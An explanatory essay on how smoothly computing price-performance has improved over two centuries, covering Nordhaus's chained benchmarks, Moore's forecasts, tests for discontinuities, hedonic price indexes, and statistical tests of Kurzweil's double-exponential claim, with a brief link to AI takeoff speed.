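# How smoothly computing price-performance has improved, and what that implies for AI

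## What is measured, and what would count as a jump

Computing price-performance is how much computing performance one inflation-adjusted dollar buys, measured for example in computations per second. For storage, performance is measured in bytes, and for communication, in bits per second. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) estimates that the price of a standard unit of computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between hand calculation in the mid-nineteenth century and the machines of 2006. It is harder to tell whether the gains came at a steady rate or whether some inventions brought many years' worth at once.

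The shape of the improvement matters for AI hardware because it affects how fast training can grow. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* attributes the fivefold yearly growth since 2020 in the computation used to train leading language models to three sources: cheaper and more powerful chips, more chips, and longer training. If price-performance climbs steadily, budgets put a rough ceiling on how fast training can grow. A jump would raise that ceiling suddenly, which affects how abrupt takeoff could be, meaning the passage of AI from roughly human-level to far greater ability.

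### The machines

Computing has passed through several paradigms, generations of machines that use different kinds of switches. A switch here is a part that can be on or off. A machine in which some switches set others can do arithmetic, and it can work faster if the switches flip faster. Nordhaus divides the history into seven stages, the first two of which predate electrical switches.

| Stage | Approximate dates | How it works |
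|---|---|---|
| Manual | to about 1900 | A clerk calculates with pen and paper |
| Mechanical | 1623–1945 | An operator turns gears and wheels by hand |
| Electromechanical | 1902–1950 | Electric power drives the moving parts |
| Relays | 1939–1944 | Electromagnets open and close metal contacts |
| Vacuum tubes | 1942–1961 | Electrodes in an airless glass tube control a current, with no moving parts |
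| Transistors | 1956–1979 | A small piece of semiconductor controls the current |
| Microprocessors | 1971–present | One silicon chip holds a whole processor |

These are the dates of the machines in Nordhaus's data, and the inventions behind them are often older. The transistor dates from 1947. The integrated circuit, a single piece of silicon that carries many transistors and their wiring, arrived around 1961, a decade before the first microprocessor. The futurist Ray Kurzweil draws one accelerating curve through five paradigms, from the electromechanical machines to the integrated circuit, which is the latest.

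The stages overlap. Nordhaus's data include vacuum-tube machines until 1961 and transistor machines from 1956, so buyers could compare the two for some years. A change of paradigm is still the obvious place to look for a jump, because a new kind of switch may not have the same limits as the old one. But the new switch may also start out only slightly better than the old one, in which case the data show no jump at the changeover.

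### Moore's two forecasts

The most famous statement about progress in computing concerns something narrower than price-performance. Gordon Moore made it as director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) begins with a cost curve. A small piece of silicon in its package costs about the same whether it carries five components (transistors, resistors and the like) or ten, so at first the cost per component falls as engineers add more. Beyond some point, too many of the chips are defective, and the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip.

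Moore observed that this cheapest size had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years. At that rate, the count would reach 65,000 by 1975. According to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's short history of the forecast, he drew his line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964.

The trend continued, and Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth into its sources to see whether it could last. Annual doubling since 1959 had increased the count about 65,000 times. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, which together make 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer circuit and device design, chiefly layouts that used less of the surface for isolation and wiring. Chips could keep growing and lines could keep shrinking, but designers had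 little surface left to reclaim, and Moore allowed them only one more factor of four. He therefore expected the count to double every two years, rather than every year, by the end of the decade. This is consistent with his breakdown, since a 640-fold gain is a little over nine doublings, or one about every 21 months over those 16 years.

Moore also changed the quantity he plotted. In 1965 he counted components on circuits of the size that gave the lowest cost per component, and in 1975 he counted them on the most complex circuits then on sale. Later descriptions of "Moore's law" changed it further. Nordhaus reports the 1975 forecast as a doubling every 18 months, a common figure that does not appear in Moore's text. Intel's *Press Kit*, from the company Moore co-founded, now describes the law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost".

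All of these versions measure parts on a chip rather than computations per dollar. Moore's own forecast for 1970 shows that components per chip can grow faster than components per dollar. He expected the chip size with the lowest cost per component to reach about 1,000 components, twenty times the 1965 figure, with each component costing a tenth as much to manufacture. A dollar would then buy only ten times as many components, and the whole chip would cost twice as much. A machine's speed also depends on how fast its transistors switch and how its designers use them. Nordhaus found that from 1982 to 2001 computer power grew 18 percent a year faster than Moore's law would imply. He also found that the cost of computation had been falling quickly since the 1940s, well before chips existed.

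### Reading a logarithmic chart

Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. A quantity that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles in

doubling time = ln(2) / ln(1 + *g*)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 37 percent a year (*g* = 0.37) the doubling time is 2.2 years, and it stays at 2.2 years however large the quantity becomes.

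This literature uses two easily confused kinds of growth rate. The formula above gives ordinary rates, in which a yearly doubling is growth of 100 percent. Nordhaus uses logarithmic rates, in which the same doubling is 69 percent, because ln(2) is about 0.69. An advantage of logarithmic rates is that a price that halves every year also falls by 69 percent, whereas in ordinary terms a 50 percent fall in price corresponds to a 100 percent rise in computations per dollar. Nordhaus reports that the cost of a computation fell by 37 percent a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 64 percent a year after that, so computations per dollar grew by about 45 percent and then about 90 percent a year in ordinary terms.

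On an ordinary chart of exponential growth, the early values are too small to see. If price-performance doubles every two years and the latest value is plotted ten centimetres above the axis, the value from twenty years earlier is only about a tenth of a millimetre above it. A logarithmic chart gives equal height to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and the steepness of the line shows the growth rate. If the line bends upwards, the growth rate is rising.

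A logarithmic scale makes big changes look small. Nordhaus's chart of the price of computing covers fifteen factors of ten. If the chart is fifteen centimetres tall, each factor of ten takes up one centimetre, and a machine twice as good as any before it would stand out by three millimetres, which is well within the scatter of the points. So progress can look smooth on such a chart and still include jumps that buyers at the time would have found dramatic.

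### A jump and a change of slope

A jump or a change of slope could break a straight line on a logarithmic chart. A jump is a sudden rise to well above the past trend, after which growth may continue at the old rate. A change of slope is a lasting change in the growth rate, with no sudden change in level. The invented series below all start by doubling every two years. In the second, a single invention multiplies performance by an extra factor of 64 between year 4 and year 6. In the third, the doubling time drops from two years to one after year 4.

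| Year | Steady trend | Jump | Change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 512 | 16 |
| 8 | 16 | 1,024 | 64 |
| 10 | 32 | 2,048 | 256 |
| 12 | 64 | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| 14 | 128 | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| 16 | 256 | 16,384 | 16,384 |

On a logarithmic chart, the second series is two parallel lines with a step between them, and the third is a single line with a bend. People living through the jump would see the whole extra gain arrive at once and without warning, while those living through the change of slope would have several years to notice that the old forecast was failing. By year 16, however, both series have reached the same value. A historian with readings only for years 4 and 16 could not tell them apart, and this problem arises wherever early machines are few and their dates uncertain.

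*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases from the history of technology, including both jumps and changes of slope. Nuclear weapons brought a jump in the energy released per unit weight of explosive, equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Total book output in Western Europe changed slope shortly after the invention of the printing press, when its doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. In his 1975 revision, Moore also forecast a change of slope, to slower growth.

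### From a factor to years of progress

A bare factor is a poor guide to how surprising a jump is, because a tenfold gain means one thing in a field that doubles every two years and another in a field that doubles every seven. The remedy is to ask how long the old trend would have needed to produce the same gain. Growth at an annual rate *g* multiplies a quantity by (1 + *g*)ⁿ in *n* years. Setting that equal to the factor and solving for *n* gives

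years = ln(factor) / ln(1 + annual growth).

At 37 percent a year, a tenfold gain takes 2.303 / 0.315, or about 7 years. At 10.5 percent a year, it takes 2.303 / 0.0998, or about 23 years.

| Earlier growth per year | Doubling time | Years of progress in a tenfold gain | Factor worth ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 6.9 years | 23 | 2.7 |
| 37% | 2.2 years | 7.3 | 23 |
| 49% | 1.7 years | 5.8 | 54 |
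| 100% | 1 year | 3.3 | 1,024 |

The answer depends heavily on which past period is used to calculate the growth rate. The 49 percent in the table is Epoch AI's estimate of growth in performance per dollar for AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, and it averages over two very different periods. Performance per dollar grew about 6 percent a year until the middle of 2024, then nearly doubled every year as spending moved to a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the largest supplier. A tenfold gain equals about 40 years of progress at the first rate and a little over 3 at the second.

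AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* uses this conversion to test for discontinuities. The researchers calculate how many years of progress at the earlier rate a new data point represents, then subtract the years since the previous point. They record a discontinuity if more than ten years remain, and a large one if more than a hundred remain. In the invented series, performance in the jump column rises 128-fold between years 4 and 6. That is seven doublings, or 14 years of progress in two, which puts the series 12 years ahead of its trend and counts as a discontinuity. The change-of-slope column rises fourfold over the same interval, which puts it only two years ahead, so it doesn't count. Because the test subtracts elapsed time, a field that stands still for decades and then returns to its old trend line in one leap has no discontinuity.

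Ten years is a demanding threshold, but some trends have met it. AI Impacts found at least one discontinuity of that size in 20 of the 38 trends it examined, though it looked for trends that seemed likely to have them, so the share among technologies in general is probably lower. The threshold is harder to reach in computing than in most fields because the normal pace is so fast. At 37 percent a year, a new machine would have to be about 23 times better than its predecessors, on top of the ordinary progress expected in the interval. A large discontinuity would take a factor of about 47 trillion, which is more than the whole gain that Nordhaus measured between hand calculation and 2006. Computing was therefore almost certain to have no large discontinuity by this standard, so the absence of one is only weak evidence that progress felt smooth to the people who bought the machines.

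The size of a jump depends on the shape of the expected curve as well as its rate. AI Impacts usually treats past progress as linear or exponential. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous nineteenth-century civilian steamship, came about 400 years early when measured against an exponential trend in warship size. It was only 11 or 13 years early, depending on the measure of size, when measured against a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate keeps rising. Similarly, someone who expects computing to accelerate will find fewer and smaller upward jumps in its record than someone who expects a constant growth rate.

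## How two centuries of machines are put on one price scale

No single test can compare a modern processor with a clerk using a pencil, because they have almost no tasks in common. Nordhaus collected prices and performance figures for 253 computing devices and linked them through a chain of tests, with different tests for different eras. He converted all the results to one unit, the speed of hand calculation, which is roughly that of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. He then compared each machine's speed with the cost of running it.

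### From addition to benchmark programs

| Test | Machines it covers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Addition time | to about 1944 | Seconds per addition, for numbers of a fixed length |
| Knight's index | 1944–1972 | Arithmetic speed, memory, and time for input and output |
| MIPS | 1944–1980s | Millions of machine instructions per second |
| Dhrystone | 1984–1990 | Speed on one short test program |
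| SPEC | from 1993 | Speed on a suite of demanding programs |

Addition time suits the earliest machines because nearly all commercial calculators before the Second World War did nothing but add. To connect them with computers, Nordhaus used a formula from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who defined computing power as the information a machine delivers per second:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

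Memory and word length are measured in bits, and a word is the number a machine handles in one step. The first bracket estimates the information in one operation. The second is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication.

The formula can be applied to ENIAC, the American vacuum-tube computer of 1946. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), an earlier version of the study, gives it a word length of 33.2 bits (ten decimal digits), a memory of 660 bits, and a speed of 5,000 additions or 385 multiplications a second. The first bracket is then 6 + 9.4 + 16.6, or 32 bits. An addition takes 0.0002 seconds and a multiplication 0.0026, so the second bracket is (0.0014 + 0.0026) / 8, or 0.0005 seconds. Dividing the first by the second gives a power of 64,000. For a clerk with five-digit words and one digit of memory, the same formula gives 16 bits every 16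 seconds, or one unit, so by this measure ENIAC was 64,000 times as fast as the clerk.

Kenneth Knight, of the research organisation RAND, wanted an index that reflected what computers actually did. In 1966 he measured how often different operations occurred in 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs, such as accounting and inventory control. The 2002 version of Nordhaus's study summarises his formula as

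power ≈ 10⁶ × √[(word length − 7) × memory / (calculation time + input-output time)]

The 2007 article prints the formula without the square root. With the root, doubling a machine's memory raises its rating by 41 percent. In Moravec's formula, doubling ENIAC's memory would add one bit to 32, a gain of 3 percent. The two formulas can therefore give the same machine quite different ratings. The 2002 appendix puts ENIAC at 40,000 times manual speed, apparently by averaging the two.

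MIPS is a cruder measure because it counts a division and an addition as one instruction each and ignores word length. Engineers later kept the name but changed the method. They ran the Dhrystone test program on a machine and divided its score by that of the VAX 11-780, a minicomputer they defined as 1 MIPS. The VAX also links the old tests to the new ones. Nordhaus rates it at about 150 million times manual speed, so a machine that runs Dhrystone ten times as fast is rated at about 1.5 billion times manual speed. SPEC, a suite of tests from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, extends the series with tasks such as playing chess, compiling code and simulating a car crash.

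None of these benchmarks weights its tasks by how much users value them, and the choice of benchmark can change the measured growth rate. Nordhaus and Eric Weese compared two suites of office programs on the same 30 personal computers, released over eleven months. Performance per dollar grew 38 percent a year on one suite and 24 percent on the other, and they could not explain the difference. From 1992 to 2002, the suite with the lower growth rate showed 52 percent growth a year, compared with 62 percent for Nordhaus's own index. All four figures are logarithmic rates.

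Small errors at each link could add up over such a long chain. As a check, Nordhaus timed a 1.7 GHz Dell computer on the kind of arithmetic the clerk did. It took 315 seconds to do a trillion additions and 60 seconds to do 100 billion multiplications. He reports that the computer was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as fast as manual calculation by Moravec's formula and 4.1 × 10¹¹ times as fast by the chained index, and he concludes that the index has not obviously drifted.

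The published times do not reproduce his first figure, however. With 32-bit words and 256 megabytes of memory, the published formula gives about 1.5 × 10¹¹. Even if the index is too high by the same factor, nearly three, the error would change the average growth rate since 1945 by less than two percentage points a year. The check also covers only addition and multiplication, so it can't show whether SPEC weights everything else sensibly.

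### From speed to price

To turn speed into price-performance, Nordhaus assigns each machine a yearly rent of 20 percent of its purchase price, made up of 10 percent for real interest (interest after inflation) and 10 percent for depreciation. He spreads the rent over 2,000 hours of use a year and adds operating costs. ENIAC cost about $3.3 million in 1996 dollars, so its rent is $660,000 a year, $330 an hour, or about 9 cents a second. At 64,000 computations a second, the rent works out to about $1.40 per million computations.

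Operating costs add only about 4 percent to the cost of ENIAC, but they make up more than four-fifths of the total for a Burroughs adding machine of 1905, presumably because someone had to sit and work it. Speed can also improve much more than the cost of a computation. In the 2002 appendix, ENIAC is 40,000 times as fast as a clerk, but its computations are only about 250 times cheaper.

The seemingly arbitrary rental assumptions matter less than one might expect. Raising depreciation to 20 percent, the figure in the text of the 2002 version, would raise every machine's capital cost by half without changing the trend in that cost. Changes over time in how many hours machines run are a bigger problem. A machine that runs day and night runs 8,760 hours a year, so the 2,000-hour assumption overstates its capital cost per computation more than fourfold.

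### The weak early data

Nordhaus and Weese found performance data for 32 technologies from before 1940, but Nordhaus considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for early machines differ by up to a factor of three. Many of these machines couldn't multiply, so he assumed their operators multiplied by repeated addition. It is also unclear what "memory" means in a machine made of counting wheels, and he treated such machines as having one word of memory.

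The speed of an abacus depends heavily on its operator. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese champion added 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds on an abacus, while the US Army's best operator in Japan took 120 seconds on an electric calculator. Judging by that contest, an abacus is about four and a half times as fast as hand calculation, but the lowest grade of Japanese abacus licence required a speed only about 10 percent faster than hand calculation. The baseline for hand calculation also changed between versions of the study. In the 2002 version, the standard clerk needed ten seconds for an addition and two minutes for a multiplication, and the clerk in the 2007 version was about 50 percent faster.

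Errors of this size matter far more at the start of the series than at the end. Nordhaus found perhaps a tenfold gain between the skilled clerk and the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s, so a threefold error could account for about half of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At the average pace since 1945, a threefold error equals less than two and a half years of progress.

### Records, gaps and wide axes

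In a database published in 2006, Koh and Magee instead grouped technologies by whether they store, transport or transform information, with computing counted as transforming. They included a device in a series only if it beat everything before it. Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, calls the underlying measures functional performance metrics. Each is an output divided by an input, such as bits per second per dollar. A telegraph line and an optical fibre can therefore be plotted on the same chart, although they share no parts.

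Keeping only records is reasonable for finding the best performance available at each date, but it also removes most of the irregularity. The table shows the cost per computation of some machines from Nordhaus's 2002 appendix, with the cheapest of them, the IBM 360/44, set to one.

| Year | Machine | Relative cost per computation | New record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Digital PDP-1 | 23 | Yes |
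| 1962 | Burroughs 5000 | 11 | Yes |
| 1963 | IBM 7040 | 170 | No |
| 1964 | CDC 6600 | 2.4 | Yes |
| 1965 | IBM 1130 | 111 | No |
| 1965 | IBM 360/65 | 2.7 | No |
| 1966 | IBM 360/44 | 1 | Yes |
| 1968 | Digital PDP-10 | 47 | No |
| 1969 | Univac 1106 | 3.0 | No |

Price-performance varies widely across the full list. Two IBM machines of 1965 differ by a factor of 40, which is about 14 years of progress at the rate Nordhaus estimated for the 1960s. The records alone fall steadily from 23 to 1 in six years, but a series limited to them would leave out 12 of the 15 machines in the appendix dated 1962 to 1969.

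A price series that tracks only record lows can never rise. HolonIQ's *Computing efficiency has halved every 1.5 years over the last 60 years* (2023), a chart of memory and storage costs, plots the lowest price recorded up to each year, so a year in which every product became more expensive would appear as a flat stretch.

Missing machines can make a series look either smoother or rougher. If the data included only the PDP-1 and the 360/44, the line between them would show steady growth of 69 percent a year, hiding the nearly fivefold fall in the best price between 1962 and 1964. If only the Burroughs 5000 were missing, the previous best would be a Honeywell machine from 1963, and the CDC 6600 would appear to beat it by a factor of 9.2 instead of 4.7. An apparent jump in a sparse series may therefore be a real advance or just the result of a machine missing from the data.

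A wide logarithmic axis makes scatter, as well as jumps, hard to see. Nordhaus's 2002 regression of price on time explains 97.5 percent of the variation in the logarithm of price, but its typical error is a factor of about 3.5, or roughly three years of progress at the average rate since 1940. The percentage is so high because prices in the sample vary by many orders of magnitude, and errors of this size are small by comparison.

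### Several series, one ancestor

Several well-known series agree on the long-run pace, but they share much of their data. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) traces their sources. A 2001 version of Nordhaus's study took much of its data from Moravec. Koh and Magee's computing data also came largely from Moravec, and Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber extended their series to 2014. Both lines of work find a tenfold gain in price-performance about every five years since the 1940s, but this agreement is weak evidence because an error in Moravec's list could affect both.

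Nordhaus found the list poorly documented and in places inaccurate, so he set out to verify it against original sources. He also drew on US Army surveys, Knight's studies and John McCallum's data on later machines.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimate is a better cross-check. They used McCallum's collection, which doesn't appear to draw directly on Moravec's, and found a tenfold gain in MIPS per dollar every 5.6 years. Their estimate still isn't fully independent of Nordhaus's, because he used McCallum's data too. For floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts), they found a tenfold gain only every 7.7 years, so changing the kind of computation made more difference than changing the dataset.

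### Why official prices fall more slowly

Government statisticians also measure the falling price of computers, usually with hedonic indexes. They fit an equation that predicts a computer's price from features such as processor speed, memory and disk size, and use it to estimate how much the price of a machine with fixed features has changed. Nordhaus compared his results with official indexes and with two academic studies of personal computers, a hedonic one by Ernst Berndt and Neal Rappaport and a performance-based one by Paul Chwelos.

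| Price index | Period | Method | Real price decline (logarithmic, % a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, computers and peripherals | 1969–2004 | Hedonic | 18.7 |
| Official, personal computers | 1990–2004 | Hedonic | 28.6 |
| Official, semiconductors | 1990–2004 | Hedonic | 50.5 |
| Berndt and Rappaport, personal computers | 1989–1999 | Hedonic | 38.3 |
| Chwelos, desktop computers | 1990–1998 | Performance | 37.2 |
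| Nordhaus, computer power | 1969–2005 | Performance | 50.7 |
| Nordhaus, computer power | 1990–2002 | Performance | 57.5 |

Because these gaps compound, a decline of 18.7 percent a year makes a product about 700 times cheaper over 35 years, while a decline of 50.7 percent a year makes it about 50 million times cheaper.

Nordhaus's main objection to hedonic indexes is that they price a computer's components rather than its performance. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) summarise his argument that the method adjusts linearly for a fixed set of features, while the features that matter keep changing. The estimates can also be unstable. In one study Nordhaus cites, the measured fall in desktop prices from 1989 to 1992 ranged from 9.7 to 36.6 percent a year, depending on the form of the equation.

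But the method can't be the whole explanation, because Berndt and Rappaport's hedonic index and Chwelos's performance-based one fall at almost the same rate. Another reason is that a computer's price covers much besides computation. In late 2005, Dell sold an $809 desktop computer with a $218 processor. Nordhaus estimates that excluding such extras would make his own index fall even faster, by 48 percent a year over four decades rather than 45.

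Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* points out that the cost of an operation ignores storage and input-output, which account for most of the cost of some systems. A hedonic index can count improvements in these parts, so it is better suited to measuring what buyers get from a whole computer. Nordhaus's measure is better suited to the narrower question of how much arithmetic a budget buys.

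Official US statistics may substantially understate the fall in the prices of information and communications technology. Byrne and Corrado (2017) found this in *ICT Prices and ICT Services* after building new quality-adjusted price indexes.

Coyle and Hampton extended the performance-based approach to 2022 by matching processors' SPEC scores to their prices. They give their rates in base-10 logarithms, which are easy to mistake for percentages. Converted to percentages, their figures show the cost of computation falling by about 36 percent a year from 2000 to 2005, while the official index they compared it with fell by about 6 percent a year. Part of that gap may arise because the index covers a residual category of "other" semiconductor devices. From 2015 to 2022, both fell by about 3 percent a year. The computation average for those years includes one SPEC measure, floating-point speed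 on a single task, on which computation became more expensive. On the other three measures, the cost fell by an average of about 9 percent a year.

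## The claim of a smooth double exponential, and its statistical tests

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted instructions per second per $1,000 of constant dollars for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The points curved upwards even on a logarithmic chart. By his reading, price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The curve passes through all five of his paradigms, so he treats Moore's law as only the latest part of a longer trend.

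This is a stronger claim than that progress sped up. Kurzweil holds that growth was double exponential, meaning that the exponential growth rate itself grew exponentially, and that one formula covers the whole century:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^[6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11]

The formula is double exponential because its exponent contains a power of 3.4. That power equals 1 in 1900 and 3.4 in 2000, so the growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century.

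| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 11 million billion | 0.9 years |

A plain exponential would gain the same number of factors of ten in each half-century, but this formula gains five by 1950 and more than nine between 1950 and 2000. The last row is a forecast. Kurzweil estimated the capacity of a human brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023.

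### Which assumption produces the acceleration

Kurzweil explains the acceleration with a feedback model, which he sets out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. The model has two main quantities: V, the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power:

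V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge and computing power then both grow by a constant percentage each year. This is a plain exponential, so the feedback between computers and knowledge isn't enough to produce the curve Kurzweil saw.

He gets the acceleration by adding a third quantity, the resources N that the world spends on computation, and assuming that they grow exponentially too:

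N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) × W

The yearly growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂N, which rises in step with spending. The solution is a double exponential:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃ / c₄) × e^(c₄t)]

So the result depends on spending growing exponentially, and on each extra dollar speeding up the growth of knowledge as much as the one before.

Kurzweil's numbers suggest that the second condition is wrong. In the model, the growth rate of computing power is proportional to spending. That growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century in his fitted formula, so spending should also have risen only 3.4-fold. But he puts spending on computation at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, which would imply about $280 billion a year in 1900, decades before the first electronic computer. Actual spending must have grown far faster, and under the model that would have produced much more acceleration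 than there is in his data. Diminishing returns to spending could close the gap, but the model doesn't include them, so it gives a reason for growth to accelerate without explaining the amount.

Small changes to the equations also give very different forecasts. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to W² instead of W, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and W becomes infinite at a finite date. Any power above 1 gives a similar result. Kurzweil considers this possibility and rejects it, partly because finite matter and energy seem unable to hold infinite knowledge and partly because he thinks the data match a double exponential. His second derivation, which uses a term proportional to W × ln(W) to represent network effects, also produces a double exponential. Since much the same account of feedback can produce any of these curves, we need data to choose between them.

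### Testing the curve on six series

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the choice on Koh and Magee's data, keeping only the machines that set records. The six series cover storage, bandwidth and calculation speed, each with and without cost taken into account, and five of them go back to the nineteenth century. Koh and Magee had fitted straight lines to the logarithms of these series, but Nagy and colleagues found that the trends were not straight and that the errors in the fits were not independent.

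They therefore fitted a more flexible curve, in which y is performance and t is time:

y = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

The shape parameter λ (lambda) decides how the curve bends. As λ approaches zero, the formula turns into a plain exponential, e^(α + βt). A positive λ gives slower growth than that, and a negative λ gives faster growth. The effect is easiest to see in the doubling time, which the formula implies is

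doubling time = ln(2) × [1 + λ(α + βt)] / β.

This is a straight line in t, with a slope of 0.69λ. If λ is −0.1, for example, the doubling time shortens by about 0.07 years every year, so a doubling time of two years would reach zero after 29 years, and performance would then be infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, which Nagy and colleagues distinguish from Kurzweil's technological singularity.

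Their model also allows neighbouring errors to be correlated. If one record lies above the trend, a record set soon afterwards probably does too, perhaps because the two machines share technology. In the model, this correlation shrinks exponentially as the time between records grows. A test that ignored it would treat a run of high points as independent evidence, and could reject the exponential trend too easily.

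Even with this allowance, λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series. Nagy and colleagues concluded that the plain exponential was wrong and that doubling times had been shrinking. Kurzweil's claim of acceleration is therefore well supported, at least in these data. The six results are not independent, though, because the series form three pairs, each covering one kind of technology, and both calculation series depend largely on Moravec's list.

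A negative λ doesn't show that the double exponential is the right replacement. Nagy and colleagues compared four curves: the plain exponential, the power function above, Kurzweil's double exponential, and a two-piece exponential, which grows at one constant rate until a break date and at another afterwards. A curve with more parameters nearly always fits better, so they scored each one with the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

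BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters, n the number of data points, and L the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the fitted curve. Lower scores are better. In a series of 40 records, one extra parameter adds 3.7 to the score, so it improves the score only if it makes the data more than about six times as probable. The plain exponential has four parameters (including two for the errors), the power function and the double exponential have five, and the two-piece exponential has six.

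The two-piece exponential beat the power function in every series except bandwidth without cost, five of the six, despite its extra parameter. The double exponential did worse than the power function in four. But Nagy and colleagues judged the differences much too small to rank the three accelerating curves, and did not rule out that the double exponential might turn out to predict best.

The two-piece curve has a sudden change of slope and describes the record at least as well as a gradual acceleration does, which weakens the case for calling the improvement smooth. Nordhaus had already reported a break in his own data around the Second World War. Nagy and colleagues let the fitting procedure choose the break dates because choosing them by eye can produce almost any pattern, and they quote the technology investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that "one can tell any choice of stories from the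 selection of segments". Even so, they declined to interpret their break dates as technological revolutions. They also expected the two-piece curve to forecast badly, since a series that has changed slope once may do so again.

The comparison is good evidence against a constant growth rate, but weak evidence about whether individual inventions brought jumps, because all four curves are continuous. Even the two-piece curve can bend but cannot jump to a new level, so a sudden tenfold gain would show up partly as error and partly as a steeper slope.

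### Why curves that agree on the past disagree on the future

Nagy and colleagues extended their four curves several decades past the data. The curves stayed close together over the recorded period but diverged widely afterwards. The table shows how this happens, using an invented example. It gives the number of times performance has doubled since year 0, and all the data come from the first 50 years.

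| Year | Plain exponential | Two-piece exponential | Double exponential | Power function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| 50 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| 75 | 27.0 | 30.5 | 33.0 | 34.7 |
| 90 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 | 57.6 |
| 100 | 36.0 | 43.0 | 54.1 | infinite |

In each of the three accelerating curves, the doubling time falls from four years to two by year 50. In the two-piece exponential, it drops abruptly to two years in year 28 and stays there. In the double exponential, the growth rate doubles every 50 years. In the power function, the doubling time falls by the same amount every year until it reaches zero in year 100.

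Over the first 50 years these three curves stay within a factor of three of each other. The typical error around Nordhaus's trend is larger, a factor of about 3.5, so with data that noisy, it would be hard to tell the curves apart. But each curve implies a different growth rate afterward, and the differences compound. By year 90 the power function is about 780,000 times as high as the two-piece exponential.

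Real data have the same problem. Nagy and colleagues could estimate a singularity date for each series, but the uncertainties were too large for the dates to mean much. They also note that performance can't become infinite, so if the power function describes the past correctly, the trend must eventually break. They warn that a curve tested only on the data used to fit it may predict poorly. A good fit to twentieth-century data is therefore only modest evidence for Kurzweil's forecasts of the twenty-first century.

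### Tuomi's objection and Kurzweil's reply

Some critics doubted that the record was regular enough to fit any formula. Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), argued that the popular versions of Moore's law, including the claim that the price of computing halves every 18 months, had never matched the evidence. He found that the number of transistors on Intel's microprocessors doubled about every 22 months in their first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 chip of the 1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Intel's MIPS ratings rose about tenfold in the first ten years, then stayed flat for three and a half years after 1982.

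Tuomi also questioned how people choose the points on such charts. A 16-kilobit memory chip was available in 1976, but he suggested that one might date it to 1983, based on the volume shipped. If performance doubles every two years, moving a point by seven years has the same effect as changing its performance by a factor of 11. Most published charts don't specify which date they use, and an author who is free to choose can make an irregular trend look smooth. Measurements of performance vary too, because a processor's speed depends on the task and on the software that translates programs into instructions. Tuomi therefore saw no well-defined measure of computing power that could be shown to grow exponentially.

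Tuomi's price evidence came mainly from hedonic studies, which at the beginning of the 1990s put the decline at 20 to 30 percent a year. He converts these rates to halving times of 45 and 32 months, but the correct figures are about 37 months at 20 percent and 23 months at 30 percent, both still longer than 18 months.

Kurzweil replied by comparing two computers he had used. One, at MIT in 1967, ran at a quarter of a MIPS and cost several million dollars. The other, which he had bought recently, ran at 1,000 MIPS and cost $2,000. He wrote that these machines could never have existed if Tuomi were right, and he accused Tuomi of trying to prove that progress was linear. Muehlhauser and Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, point out that Tuomi had not said this. They think Tuomi used "exponential" to mean growth at a constant rate, while Kurzweil used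 it much more loosely.

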